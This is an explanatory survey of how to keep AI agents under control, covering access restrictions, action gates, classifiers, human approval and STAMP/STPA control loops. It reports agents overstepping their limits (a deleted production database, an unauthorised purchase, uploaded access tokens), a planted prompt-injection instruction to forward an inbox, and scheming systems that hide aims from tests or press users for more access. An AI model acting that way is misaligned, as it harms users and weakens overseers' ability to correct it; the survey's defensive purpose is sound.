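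Even if every restriction on the agent's access holds, its reports and advice can still lead people to take harmful actions or fail to take necessary ones. The agent may leave a fault out of its report, and engineers who have stopped reading the logs will not notice until the equipment fails. It may report a fault that does not exist, sending a crew to the wrong substation while the real problem gets worse. It may give a plausible but mistaken reason for switching off a line, and an engineer may act on it.

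CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes similar dangers for AI in the systems that run physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published it with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. Its examples of risk are models of a physical process that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes. The log reader cannot bypass a safety process by itself, but it could contribute to a bypass if engineers start relying on its summary instead of doing their own inspection. Its model of normal operation could also go out of date as the company replaces equipment.

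### Working backwards from a system's mistakes

The power company had to guess which affordances were dangerous. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes a way to base such choices on evidence. The paper, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, directly extends the Apollo framework, which Pistillo also worked on.

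The method uses a *benchmark*, a set of test questions with known answers, and has three stages. A deployer gives an AI system questions that resemble the work it would do. The deployer then takes the questions that the system gets wrong, provided the errors are statistically significant, and lists the affordances and permissions it would need to carry out each wrong answer in reality. Finally, the deployer restricts those that a wrong answer needs and the right answer does not:

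restrictions = (access that the wrong answers need) − (access that the right answer needs)

Pistillo and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case. An AI assistant at an American intelligence agency receives 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines have no legible classification mark, because the note-taker left it out or the scan blurred it. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks for a summary.

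The question has four possible responses. The assistant could mark every unmarked line top secret and tell nobody, which risks overclassifying them. It could mark them all unclassified and use them in the summary, which risks showing the analyst top-secret material. It could leave the lines unmarked and use them anyway, which carries the same risk. The correct response is to propose a mark and a confidence level for each line, ask a human classifier to review them, leave the unmarked lines out of the summary, and tell the analyst it has done so.

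The paper lists four affordances and ten permissions that the wrong responses would plausibly need. It then removes two of the permissions, so the assistant may no longer write marks into the notes or draw on unmarked lines in a summary. The correct response needs neither permission, because the assistant can still propose marks without entering them. Enforcing these restrictions would make all three wrong responses impossible while still letting the assistant do its job.

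Pistillo and colleagues report no results from any real model. The example shows how a deployer would apply the method, but not whether it would reduce harm or produce a manageable set of restrictions across hundreds of questions. The subtraction also cannot remove access that right and wrong answers share. The assistant needs to read top-secret documents to compare them with the notes, so it might still put a line marked top secret into a summary for the wrong person unless something enforces the limit on what its summaries may contain.

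A multiple-choice question also covers only the mistakes its author thought of. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks can be unrealistic and incomplete, and that a system may recognise that it is being tested. A scheming system of the kind Carlsmith describes would choose the right answers, so the deployer would have no errors to work from. The method is therefore better suited to finding honest mistakes than hidden aims, and Pistillo and colleagues present it as a complement to other ways of finding threats.

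### Why the restrictions may not last

Stix and colleagues expect their framework to become less effective, partly because restrictions make a system less useful. An email assistant that sees only the current conversation cannot find what a client wrote last month. As systems improve, deployers give up more by restricting them, and will come under pressure to lift the restrictions.

More advanced systems may also persuade or compel people to lift the restrictions, or find a way round them that nobody can foresee today. In the email example, Stix and colleagues discuss whether the assistant should be able to ask its user for more access. They judge the risk of manipulation to be low if it cannot ask. That seems right if asking means using a request button, but it is harder to guarantee that a system cannot ask when its job is to write to people. The power company's log reader could write in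 every morning report that it would have caught a fault sooner with live data. This might be true, and the engineers could not easily tell whether it was useful advice or manipulation.

Stix and colleagues expect society to reach what they call a *state of vulnerability* if restrictions weaken while capabilities grow. In this state, a sufficiently capable AI system has enough resources, affordances and permissions to cause loss of control, or could obtain them without further human help. Society can be in this state before anything has gone wrong, but a single trigger would then be enough to cause loss of control.

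They describe two routes to it. People may create the state by giving capable systems broad access in high-stakes settings, because they misjudge the danger or accept it for the benefits. Or an AI system may widen its own access. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, adds that both may happen together. Security agencies already treat unauthorised gains in access as a practical concern with agents. CISA (2026) and five partner agencies issued guidance on AI agents in May, and the announcement listed privilege escalation, in which a program gains more access than it should have, among the new risks.

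Stix and colleagues go on to argue that loss of control is then highly likely to follow. They draw the possible futures as a branching diagram and conclude that most branches end badly. But the number of branches says nothing about how probable each one is. Their comparison with rolling dice is more persuasive. Each change to a system, its task or its access creates a new chance of disaster, and small chances add up. If every change carries the same independent probability *p* of causing loss of control, the probability that it happens at least once in *n* changes is

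1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an invented *p* of one in a thousand, the result is about 10 percent after 100 changes and 63 percent after 1,000. With a *p* of one in a million, it is about 0.1 percent after 1,000 changes. The conclusion depends on numbers that Stix and colleagues chose not to estimate, and on whether safeguards improve faster than risky deployments multiply. Their more modest claim, that nobody could prove in advance that such a world was safe, is much harder to dispute.

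They recommend avoiding the state of vulnerability if possible. If society enters it anyway, they recommend several layers of protection to hold off the danger, including emergency plans, tests suited to each deployment, limits on what systems can do, and close monitoring by people and other AI systems. These protections would have to be maintained permanently, since any later change could bring the danger back.

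### Failure without a bad aim

The trigger in this account is a *malfunction*, which for Stix and colleagues includes both *misalignment* and *pure malfunction*. A misaligned system has goals, and therefore actions, that differ from what people intended. In a pure malfunction, a system stops working properly although nothing is wrong with its goals. For example, users of GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI language models, found that certain rare strings of letters produced strange replies. When a user asked what one of these strings referred to, one model explained the word "distribute" instead.

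The classification partly reconciles the EU code, in which loss of control may emerge from misalignment, with the international report, which lists it among the risks from malfunction. But Stix and colleagues include plain malfunction mainly because, even if researchers solved alignment completely, systems would still contain faults that nobody discovers until they cause trouble. An agent with good goals and access to a city's circuit breakers could still black out the city because of a software error.

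The clearest advantage of focusing on access is that an operator can limit what a system is able to do without knowing its intent. Gruetzemacher's emergency plan treats accidental and adversarial cases differently, so responders must judge whether the system is working against them. If the power company never connected its agent to the breakers, the agent could not have switched anything off, and the company can work out later whether a strange report came from a bad goal or a coding error.

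Even the broad category of malfunction may be too narrow. Stix and colleagues hold that loss of control is implausible without a malfunction, but *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* points out that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. Suppose the engineers tell the log reader to leave out minor faults, and it does. The engineers then forget the instruction and take a short report to mean a quiet night, so they miss a run of minor faults at one substation that would have worried anyone who saw it. The log reader followed its instructions, the log server worked, and the engineers read every report. This counts as a malfunction only if the word covers the whole arrangement of people and machines.

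The STAMP/STPA paper examines such arrangements and leaves out alignment. That scope is useful for finding hazards at a power company, but not for judging whether the agent itself is trustworthy.

### The two accounts side by side

The focus on reasoning and the focus on what a system can carry out call for different knowledge, and they fail in different ways.

| | Focus on reasoning | Focus on execution |
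|---|---|---|
| What people must know | Whether the system has aims that nobody intended, and whether tests would reveal them | What the system can reach, what it has permission to do, and what harm each could cause |
| When it acts | During training and testing, and in use when someone reads the reasoning | Before deployment, and again when the model, the task or its access changes |
| What it misses | Accidents with no bad aim behind them, and aims that the system hides successfully | Harm through access that the task needs, through people who trust the output, and through connections that nobody noticed |
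| What protection remains if it is wrong | None of its own, because a system with bad aims can use everything within its reach | The system still lacks whatever access people withheld, as long as the restriction holds |

The last row is the best argument for dealing with access first. If a developer misjudges a model's aims, every company that relied on that judgement is exposed at once. But if the power company misjudges its log-reading agent, the worst the agent can do directly is send a misleading report or draft a bad ticket.

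Restricting access is not enough to control the risk, because restrictions protect least where a task itself requires dangerous access. An agent that carries out AI research has to write and run code, perhaps on the same computers that train new models, and it could not do the research without that access. Good aims would help there in a way that restrictions could not. They would also help in situations that nobody had foreseen and written a rule for.

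Apollo Research draws on both accounts. According to its *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts*, it has urged American defence and intelligence agencies to test models for scheming and to run control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards around a model would hold if the model worked against them. In May 2026 it also called for evaluators to have deeper access to models' internals, because models' awareness that they are being tested can undermine the assessments. The six agencies' 2026 guidance is similarly broad. Its five areas of risk are privileges, behaviour, design and configuration, structure, and accountability, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

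Even combined, the two accounts leave some actions undecided. The company cannot remove the invoice agent's ability to pay invoices, because the agent needs it to do its job, and nobody can yet prove that the agent's aims are good. The company can decide in advance how much the agent may spend and whom it may pay, but whether a particular payment should go through is a separate decision that depends on facts that did not exist when the company set the permissions.

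## The view that each consequential action needs a check before it runs

Some researchers and engineers would check each of the invoice agent's payments when the agent requests it, and let no consequential action run until it passes. At that point the action is fully specified but has not yet done any harm, and the checker can judge it without working out the agent's aims. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may go further than its user wanted, make an honest mistake, follow hostile instructions planted in what it reads, or pursue a goal of its own. In all four cases, the defence is to block the action.

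### The reference monitor

The idea dates back to at least the early 1970s, when the US Air Force needed computers that people with different security clearances could use at the same time. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's view that existing systems could contain accidents and errors but could not withstand a deliberate attack by a user. The panel thought designers had to build security in from the start because there was little chance of adding it later. It also wanted controls on both users and the parts of the operating system that act on a user's behalf, as AI agents do.

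Security engineers call the mechanism that does this checking a *reference monitor*. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restates its three requirements: every relevant access passes through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small and well specified enough for people to analyse. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned the first of these requirements into a design principle, *complete mediation*. The paper also advises designers to refuse access unless a rule permits it. Its glossary defines a *prescript* as a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives someone a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

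Checking only consequential actions is compatible with complete mediation if the gate receives every request and a simple rule lets the harmless ones through.

### What changes when an agent makes the request

In conventional software, programmers fix in advance which operation can follow which. An agent receives a goal and chooses its operations as it goes, working from text that mixes its user's instructions with whatever else it has read. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives the example of an assistant that has to write a report from approved records and can either process them itself or send them to an outside service. Only the second option discloses the records to another organisation, so permission to write the report does not settle whether the assistant may use that service.

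Zhou and Zhang also separate information from authority. The agent may take facts for its task from a document it reads, but it may not treat anything in the document as approval. In the invoice example, the agent may take an account number from the invoice. If the invoice also says that head office has approved the new account, that is only a claim by whoever wrote it.

Checking every action is harder than it used to be, because one tool call can have several effects. A check on tool calls may cover a request to run a program but not what the program then does. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore places the check at the lower level of *system calls*, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. It can block one harmful operation within a tool's work and let the rest continue. *Kairos* (2026) monitors data entering and leaving the agent's isolated environment, on the grounds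 that tool-level monitors capture only the actions an agent declares. Lower-level checks cover more but provide less context for judging an action. A system call shows which file a program is trying to open or which address it is trying to contact, which is little help in deciding whether a company owes a supplier 4,000 euros.

### Why an instruction is not a gate

Two accidents mentioned earlier, both from 2025, show what happens when a limit exists only in the conversation. OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's consent, and a model on Replit, a service for building software, deleted a production database. Both users had said what they wanted, but their instructions were only input to the model, and no check outside the model stopped it from violating them.

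A gate on the purchase would have held the order until the user confirmed the seller and price. A gate on the database would have blocked any command that deleted or altered data until the user lifted the restriction. Neither gate would have depended on knowing why the agent made the request. A read-only credential would also have worked for the database.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar incidents with its own agents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server. In others, agents uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all of these to overeager models taking initiative that users had not intended.

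Experiments with planted instructions support the same conclusion. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compared defences on ASB, a benchmark in which attackers hide commands in the material an agent reads. Three of the defences only changed the wording of the prompt, for example by repeating the user's task or telling the model to disregard other commands, and they did little to reduce successful attacks. An agent overstepping its own user's instructions is a different problem, but protecting against either one through the prompt relies on the model to follow the text it receives.

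Instructions are still worth giving because they can make bad requests less frequent, and a gate may need them as a record of what the user wanted.

### A gate, step by step

When the agent proposes a payment, the harness sends the tool call to the gate instead of the bank, so no money can move yet. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the cycle that follows as intercept, evaluate and commit.

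The gate first fixes the payee, account number, amount, currency, date and invoice. Wu and colleagues insist that no relevant detail be left open, so "pay the printer" and "pay up to 5,000 euros" are not specific enough. The gate then computes a *fingerprint* of the details, a short code that changes if anyone alters any of them.

Next it checks authority and the current state. The agent must have permission to make this kind of payment for this manager, the supplier must still be on the approved list, and the invoice must still be unpaid. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* writes this check as a prediction. If *s* is the current state and *t* is the tool call, a function Δ gives the state that would result:

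s′ = Δ(s, t)

The policy then allows or blocks the call according to *s′*. Suppose the company also limits the agent to 20,000 euros a day, and the agent has already paid out 17,000. The new payment of 4,000 euros would bring the total to 21,000, so the gate blocks it. A gate that judged each call separately would have allowed the payment, because it is below the limit for a single payment.

The gate can allow an action, refuse it, hold it, or escalate it by passing the decision to a person. According to *Kairos*, a monitor that can only allow or refuse actions has to err towards either blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through, because the user's intent is often unclear. The *Kairos* monitor can also hold an action. File changes can go into a staging area and take effect later, while a payment or a message to someone else has to wait. If the gate finally refuses a held payment,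 it must notify the agent, which might otherwise carry on as if the payment had gone through.

If the answer is yes, the gate issues an *execution grant*, which authorises this one action once. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system in which the monitor can add a credential to a web request on the server side after the policy has allowed the request. If the bank credential is handled this way, the agent never holds it and so cannot use it to pay without passing the gate.

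Finally, the gate logs the action, the rule it applied, any person who approved it, and the outcome. The bank's response needs its own entry, because using a permission to make a payment does not prove that the money arrived.

### A rule for the 4,000 euro invoice

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a method for turning general requirements into checks like this one. Its example is a purchasing agent that may order only from approved vendors and needs human approval for purchases above 5,000 euros, which is similar to the finance department's rule. Under this method, the company writes each control in seven parts.

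| Part of the control | For the invoice |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The invoice agent, on behalf of the manager |
| Kind of action | Creating a payment order |
| What it affects | The company's bank account |
| Conditions | The facts that the rule below tests |
| Possible decisions | Allow, deny or escalate |
| Evidence | A signed record of the order, the version of the rule and the decision |
| Owner | The head of finance |

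The rule itself could read:

1. If the company has already paid the invoice, deny the payment.
2. Otherwise, send it to a finance officer if the supplier is not on the approved list, the account number differs from the supplier's record, the amount or currency differs from the purchase order, the amount is 5,000 euros or more, or any of these facts is missing.
3. Otherwise, allow the payment once.

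The 4,000 euro payment passes if the records match. Comparing it with the purchase order is meant to catch mistakes that a spending limit cannot, such as reading "4.000" as four euros.

Many requirements cannot become rules of this kind. Koch would check an action just before it runs mainly where the harm has to be prevented beforehand, the relevant facts are available to a machine in time, the rule is precise, and the decision takes little ethical judgement. The case for a check is stronger if a mistake would be hard to undo and the log can provide clear evidence of what happened. The approved-vendor list and the spending limit meet these conditions, but a requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly does not, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review of exceptions.

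The criteria can conflict. Ending a contract with a long-standing supplier may be hard to undo, which favours a check beforehand, but deciding whether it is justified requires judgement rather than a precise rule. Koch's default for such cases is to ask a person. The method also depends on the previous view, because Koch holds that filtering actions usually cannot make an agent safe if nobody has narrowed its broad access. Koch has not tested the method on a real deployment.

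### When an approval goes out of date

An approval that was reasonable when given may no longer fit the facts when the action runs. Suppose a finance officer approves a payment at 9 a.m. and the harness sends it at 4 p.m. In between, a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand, the supplier may have reported that criminals are sending invoices in its name, the head of finance may have lowered the limit, or the agent may have replaced the account number after reading another email.

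Agents make such gaps more likely because they work for long periods and pass tasks to one another. Zhou and Zhang describe queued messages that outlast their approval, and helper agents that keep working after the main agent has changed its plan.

Wu and colleagues respond by tying each approval to the conditions under which it was given. The decision record contains fingerprints of the action, the evidence and the relevant circumstances, along with the policy versions and a validity period. When the agent tries to use its grant, the gate checks all of these again. It classes each required piece of evidence as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only valid evidence counts. If something has changed, the agent cannot use the grant, and the gate must decide again on the new facts rather than treat the action as refused.

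Their worked example is a transfer in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. A treasury request allows a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC to Alice, and the agent proposes 7,500. A company-wide policy caps transfers at 10,000 and requires proof that Alice is an approved recipient and that the account holds enough to cover the transfer. A second policy, which can tighten the first but never loosen it, lowers the cap to 9,000 and requires a set number of people to approve. The proposal meets every condition, so the agent gets a grant. If the recipient then changes to Bob, or the approval expires, the grant no longer works.

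The design's creators, who all work for a security company, tested it with a small program that kept its records in memory and moved no real money. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, one request tried to use a grant while another revoked it, and no transfer followed a revocation. The tests show that a computer can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules would protect a company's bank account.

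The final check, the use of the grant and the transfer must happen as a single step, so that nothing can change between them. This requirement would be difficult to meet in practice. A single database can do it, but a company and its bank run separate systems, and the company cannot freeze the bank's records while its own gate finishes checking. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, a single-use grant stops the harness from paying twice, but someone still has to find out whether the first payment went through.

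Exact matching could also be a nuisance. The recorded circumstances in the example include the account balance, so an unrelated payment into the account would make the grant unusable. A busy company would probably record that the balance was sufficient rather than the exact amount.

### Fixed rules

Written rules are the most predictable way to decide whether an action may run. Shi and colleagues' Progent system checks the name and details of every tool call against a list of rules. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow one, and the system blocks any call that no rule covers. When Progent blocks a call, it can end the session, bring in the user, or return a message telling the agent to find another way.

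The main example in the Progent paper is an agent that summarises a user's recent emails and sends the summary to the user on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The rules let the agent read the 20 latest emails and send Slack messages only to the user. They don't allow it to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt even if the instruction has fooled the agent, and the agent then finishes the summary.

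Nobody could write such a precise list by hand for every task. Progent has a language model draft it from the user's request, before the agent has read anything that an outsider could have altered. The model can then propose changes as the agent learns more. An *SMT solver*, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, compares each new policy *P′* with the current policy *P*. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

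A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means the new policy allows only what the old one allowed. Any other change needs approval, so without approval the agent's permissions can only shrink. In the tests, 6 percent of the changes needed approval.

Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. GPT-4o both ran the agents and wrote the rules, though Progent also reduced successful attacks against agents built on other models.

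For these headline results, the system approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this as a worst case, and the low figures are more impressive without human help. But automatic approval also meant that the mathematical guarantee restricted nothing in those tests, so the results mostly reflect how well GPT-4o wrote rules. When a person reviewed the first policy and each later expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

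*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, which people often fail to write. It adds that hostile text in a tool's results could lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. Requiring approval helps only if the approver notices and refuses.

Rules also allow harmful actions that look like ordinary work. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attacker from persuading an agent to prefer one valid product over another. The invoice rule would allow a payment for goods that never arrived if the supplier was approved and the paperwork matched. Both benchmarks test agents that outsiders have tried to hijack, so they provide little direct evidence about an agent with a hidden aim.

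### Classifiers

A classifier can judge actions that nobody listed in advance. *AgentBouncer* combines preset rules that apply to every task with a language model that judges whether an operation is necessary and safe, given the task. The system stores the model's decisions so that the same request gets the same answer for the rest of the session.

Anthropic's auto mode is a more widely available example. Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic found that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier takes over most of these decisions.

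Many actions skip the classifier. Reading and searching files don't need its approval because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder don't because the user can review and undo them later. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes to files elsewhere. Turning on auto mode also suspends any earlier permission broad enough to let the agent run any code, because such a permission would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

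The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it, works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, it wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. This reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4 percent but also let more dangerous actions through. More than twenty default rules define what the classifier should block, such as destroying data, disabling logs, or changing shared systems without review. Users can adapt these rules and specify which servers and services they trust.

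The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removed the tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. Including both made the classifier worse at detecting overeager actions, while providing only the tool calls led it to block actions that users had clearly requested.

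Anthropic considers checking actions with a classifier complementary to monitoring a chain of thought, although the two are almost opposites. The classifier may block a harmful action even when the model hides its reasoning, and a monitor that reads the reasoning may catch a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless.

The restricted view would be a serious drawback for checking invoice payments. A classifier of this design would receive the manager's instruction to pay and the account number in the tool call, but not the invoice, which the agent read through a tool. It therefore could not check whether the account number came from the invoice or the agent had made it up. A simple rule that compares the account number with the supplier's record would catch a false one.

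When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the user to decide. If no user is present, it ends the process. These limits leave room for occasional wrongful blocks but keep the agent from retrying indefinitely.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, still recommends using the feature in isolated environments. It warns that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is unclear or it has too little information about the environment. The engineering article adds that auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

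### People

A person can use knowledge that is not in any database. A finance officer may remember that the printer went out of business in the spring, or find it odd that a one-employee firm has sent three invoices in a week. Koch would have people handle the ambiguous and high-impact decisions, where such knowledge matters most.

With a *single approval*, one person decides whether the action runs. The approval screen should show the exact action that the gate has fixed, with the payment's account number next to the one on the supplier's record. The approval should apply only to those details. One system that Zhou and Zhang survey does this by giving the credentials to a separate custodian, which carries out an operation only if it matches the description the user approved. This prevents anyone from changing the payment after the officer approves it, but it does not help if the officer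 approves without reading.

*Dual approval* requires two people to agree. It follows another principle from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which holds that a mechanism needing two keys is more robust than one needing a single key. The benefit depends on what each person checks. If the officer confirms that the goods arrived and the treasurer phones the supplier about the account number, each can find an error that the other would miss. If both read the same screen, one misleading entry may deceive them both.

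People can also approve a whole plan. On Friday morning the officer might approve a list of forty payments, and the agent would work through them without asking again. This saves a lot of time and lets the officer notice patterns that are hidden when payments are reviewed one at a time. But an agent's plan is often incomplete when it starts. Under Wu and colleagues' scheme, a plan can never receive an execution grant, because details may still change. The gate would have to compare each payment with the approved list and escalate any that differed.

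Approving a list also commits the company to later payments before anyone has seen how the earlier ones turned out. If the first payment goes to the wrong account, the officer can withdraw approval for the other thirty-nine only if someone notices the mistake before the agent finishes.

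## The view that control means noticing, stopping and reversing in time

Whether the officer can save the other thirty-nine payments depends on how soon someone notices the first wrong one, how long people take to decide what to do, and how quickly an order to stop takes effect. On a view from safety engineering, these times are the real measure of the company's control over the agent. A company that finds a bad payment within minutes, stops the agent and gets the money back is still in control, even if nobody yet knows why the agent made the payment.

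*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that write code inside the company that developed them. Under its definition, people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes these agents make within the time needed to prevent serious harm. An engineer who can stop an agent only after it has caused serious harm therefore does not have control of it.

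### Accidents as failed loops

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) as an alternative to traditional accident analysis, which looks for the part that broke. STAMP treats safety as a matter of control and can explain accidents in which every part worked. A *controller*, which may be a person, a team or a machine, sends commands to a *controlled process* through an *actuator* and receives *feedback* about the process through a *sensor*. The controller also needs a *process model*, an understanding of how the process works and what state it is in. Accidents happen when this loop fails to keep the process within safe limits.

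For the invoice agent, the controller could be the finance officer, the actuator a pause button in the harness, and the sensor a log of payments. Suppose the log updates only at midnight. The button works, the log is accurate and the officer reads it carefully every morning, but the agent can still pay the wrong account all day before anyone knows, because the loop is too slow.

The essay *Engineering a Safer World* applies the loop to AI companies and their regulators. It reviews Leveson's book of the same title and draws on risk modelling at the UK AI Security Institute. A company that deploys an agent sees what it does mainly through logs, so if the logs were false, the company could not tell that anything was wrong. If an agent copied itself to outside computers, the company could not see or stop the copy. A regulator might have all the information it needs but too few people to analyse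 it.

The essay also describes AI as an unusual process to control because, unlike a chemical plant, a capable AI system could influence any level of the hierarchy that supervises it, whether on its own account or because someone directed it to. Weakening one safeguard could then make the next easier to weaken. The essay therefore treats loss of control as a process that unfolds over time, even if there is eventually a point of no return. That gives people more chances to intervene than a single decisive moment would, but each chance helps only if the feedback still works.

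### Four ways a command can be unsafe

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method that engineers use to search for such failures before an accident. They list the outcomes they want to prevent, draw the controllers and processes, and examine every command. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

1. The controller does not give it when it is needed.
2. The controller gives it in a situation where it causes harm.
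3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or keeps it in force too long.

Carlucci and colleagues applied the method to a generic AI company reconstructed from developers' public documents. Software engineers there use a coding agent, and a safety and security team oversees both. The commands in the analysis include changing the agent's permissions and ending an *instance*, which is one running copy of the AI system.

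| Kind of unsafe command | Changing permissions | Ending a running instance |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | An engineer leaves the agent with more permissions than its task needs | An engineer leaves an instance running after it stops responding in the chat, or the safety team leaves one running while it produces harmful output |
| Given when harmful | An engineer changes permissions that were appropriate | An engineer or the safety team ends an instance that is working normally |
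| Too early or too late | An engineer changes permissions after the agent has finished the task | An engineer waits until the instance has refused several commands, or acts before it is clear that it is unresponsive; the safety team acts after the harmful output |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | None listed | None listed |

The last row is empty in the study, probably because both commands take effect at a single moment. But the restrictions that follow stay in place, and people can lift them at the wrong time. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, the December 2025 study that Fillingham also worked on, gives the example of people who take an agent out of operation, come to believe it is safe and put it back. A company could make the same mistake with permissions by restoring them before anyone has found the cause of an incident.

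Ending an instance that is working normally can do harm. An agent that is replacing a set of files may have deleted the old ones but not yet written the new ones, leaving nothing usable. It may also leave a shared resource locked. And a false alarm can make colleagues slower to obey the next order. These risks are a reason to practise stopping an agent and to design its work so that an interruption does little damage, but they are a poor reason to wait when the agent is doing something dangerous.

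Carlucci and colleagues listed the unsafe commands, then looked for what could cause them. A language model produced about 250 scenarios, the researchers checked them, and a second instance of the model grouped them into about thirty general types. Several of these are reasons an order to end an AI instance might come too late. The safety team may see the problem at once but have to wait for approval, or each team may assume that another is dealing with it. The warning may also sit in a queue or get lost among thousands of routine messages.

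Carlucci and colleagues do not report how often any of this happens, and they declined to rank the scenarios because AI companies do not publish the data needed to estimate how likely each one is. They also note that other analysts would probably have produced a different list. The analysis is most useful as a set of questions that a company can ask about its own arrangements.

### Actuators, sensors and delays

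The December 2025 study describes in more detail the parts that connect people to an AI system. The actuators include changing the system's standing instructions, adding safeguards to the interface that other programs use to access it, putting another AI system in charge of it, and shutting it down in an emergency. Some are much slower than others. An emergency shutdown may take seconds, while a software update may involve several teams, testing and approval.

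The study illustrates the delay with an invented intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to find bomb plots in private chats. When suspects change the way they talk, the agent's controllers have to update what it looks for. After they decide on the update, the agent keeps missing threats they can already describe until the update takes effect. Noticing and deciding quickly would not help much if the update took a week.

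Sensors can fail when the information people need is wrong, missing, late or too plentiful to read. The agency's staff get feedback by checking samples of the conversations that the agent flagged and of those it did not, and by comparing its warnings with other intelligence. The comparison is especially useful because the outside information does not pass through the agent. A company could similarly compare its agent's account of the day's payments with the bank's statement.

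An order can also fail between the sender and the system. An AI system usually has to verify that a command comes from someone authorized to give it, and if that check fails, a legitimate order to stop has no effect. Networks can lose or delay messages too. A safer design would therefore give operators at least one way to stop the system that works even if it does not accept their authority.

If the system acts faster than people can respond, then even with good feedback they have to predict what it will do and intervene in advance. According to the study, such predictions are likely to be poor for a complex AI system. In that case, it makes more sense for people to set an automatic response beforehand. For example, the harness could pause the invoice agent after two payments to accounts that do not match the suppliers' records.

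Even a good loop can deteriorate. After a long period without accidents, people may stop checking carefully, or their understanding of the system may be out of date. Carlucci and colleagues describe a more sudden case, in which a company switches to a new model overnight but keeps monitors tuned to the old one. Both studies rely on public material or invented cases, and neither shows how common these problems are. The December study recommends regular audits, and procedures for checking the controls whenever the system changes.

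### Four requirements for control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* places the loop within a more general account of control, which it defines as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. The goals cannot be things that are certain to happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. Luck does not count either, so someone who wins a fair lottery did not control the result. In this account, people or groups need four things to be in control.

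Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them. A government that cannot meet to pass laws has lost some control even if every ministry is still running. Changing goals matters as much as setting them. A traveller stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can keep most of the holiday by booking a later flight, but may lose all of it by refusing to change the plan.

The people controlling a system must also have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and any of the three can fail. Sensing failed on Air France Flight 447 when ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. Before the space shuttle Challenger took off in 1986, engineers correctly identified the danger of launching in the cold, but NASA's managers decided to go ahead.

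The third requirement is enough capacity to respond to whatever might go wrong, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called *requisite variety*. A heating system lacks it if a blizzard overwhelms the boiler, or if the boiler is powerful enough but the thermostat reads the temperature too rarely. The paper distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do. If a company's equipment can shut down any of its agents in seconds, but its rules require three signatures and one signatory is on holiday, the company has less capacity in practice than its equipment provides.

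Finally, the parts of the system must work towards the same ends as the whole. If a delivery firm pays drivers a bonus for scanning each parcel at the customer's address, a dishonest driver could scan a parcel, collect the bonus and keep the parcel. Tighter rules can help align the parts with the whole, but they also reduce capacity. A driver allowed to use only one route cannot go round a closed road. Likewise, an AI agent's permissions can be so narrow that it cannot undo its own mistake.

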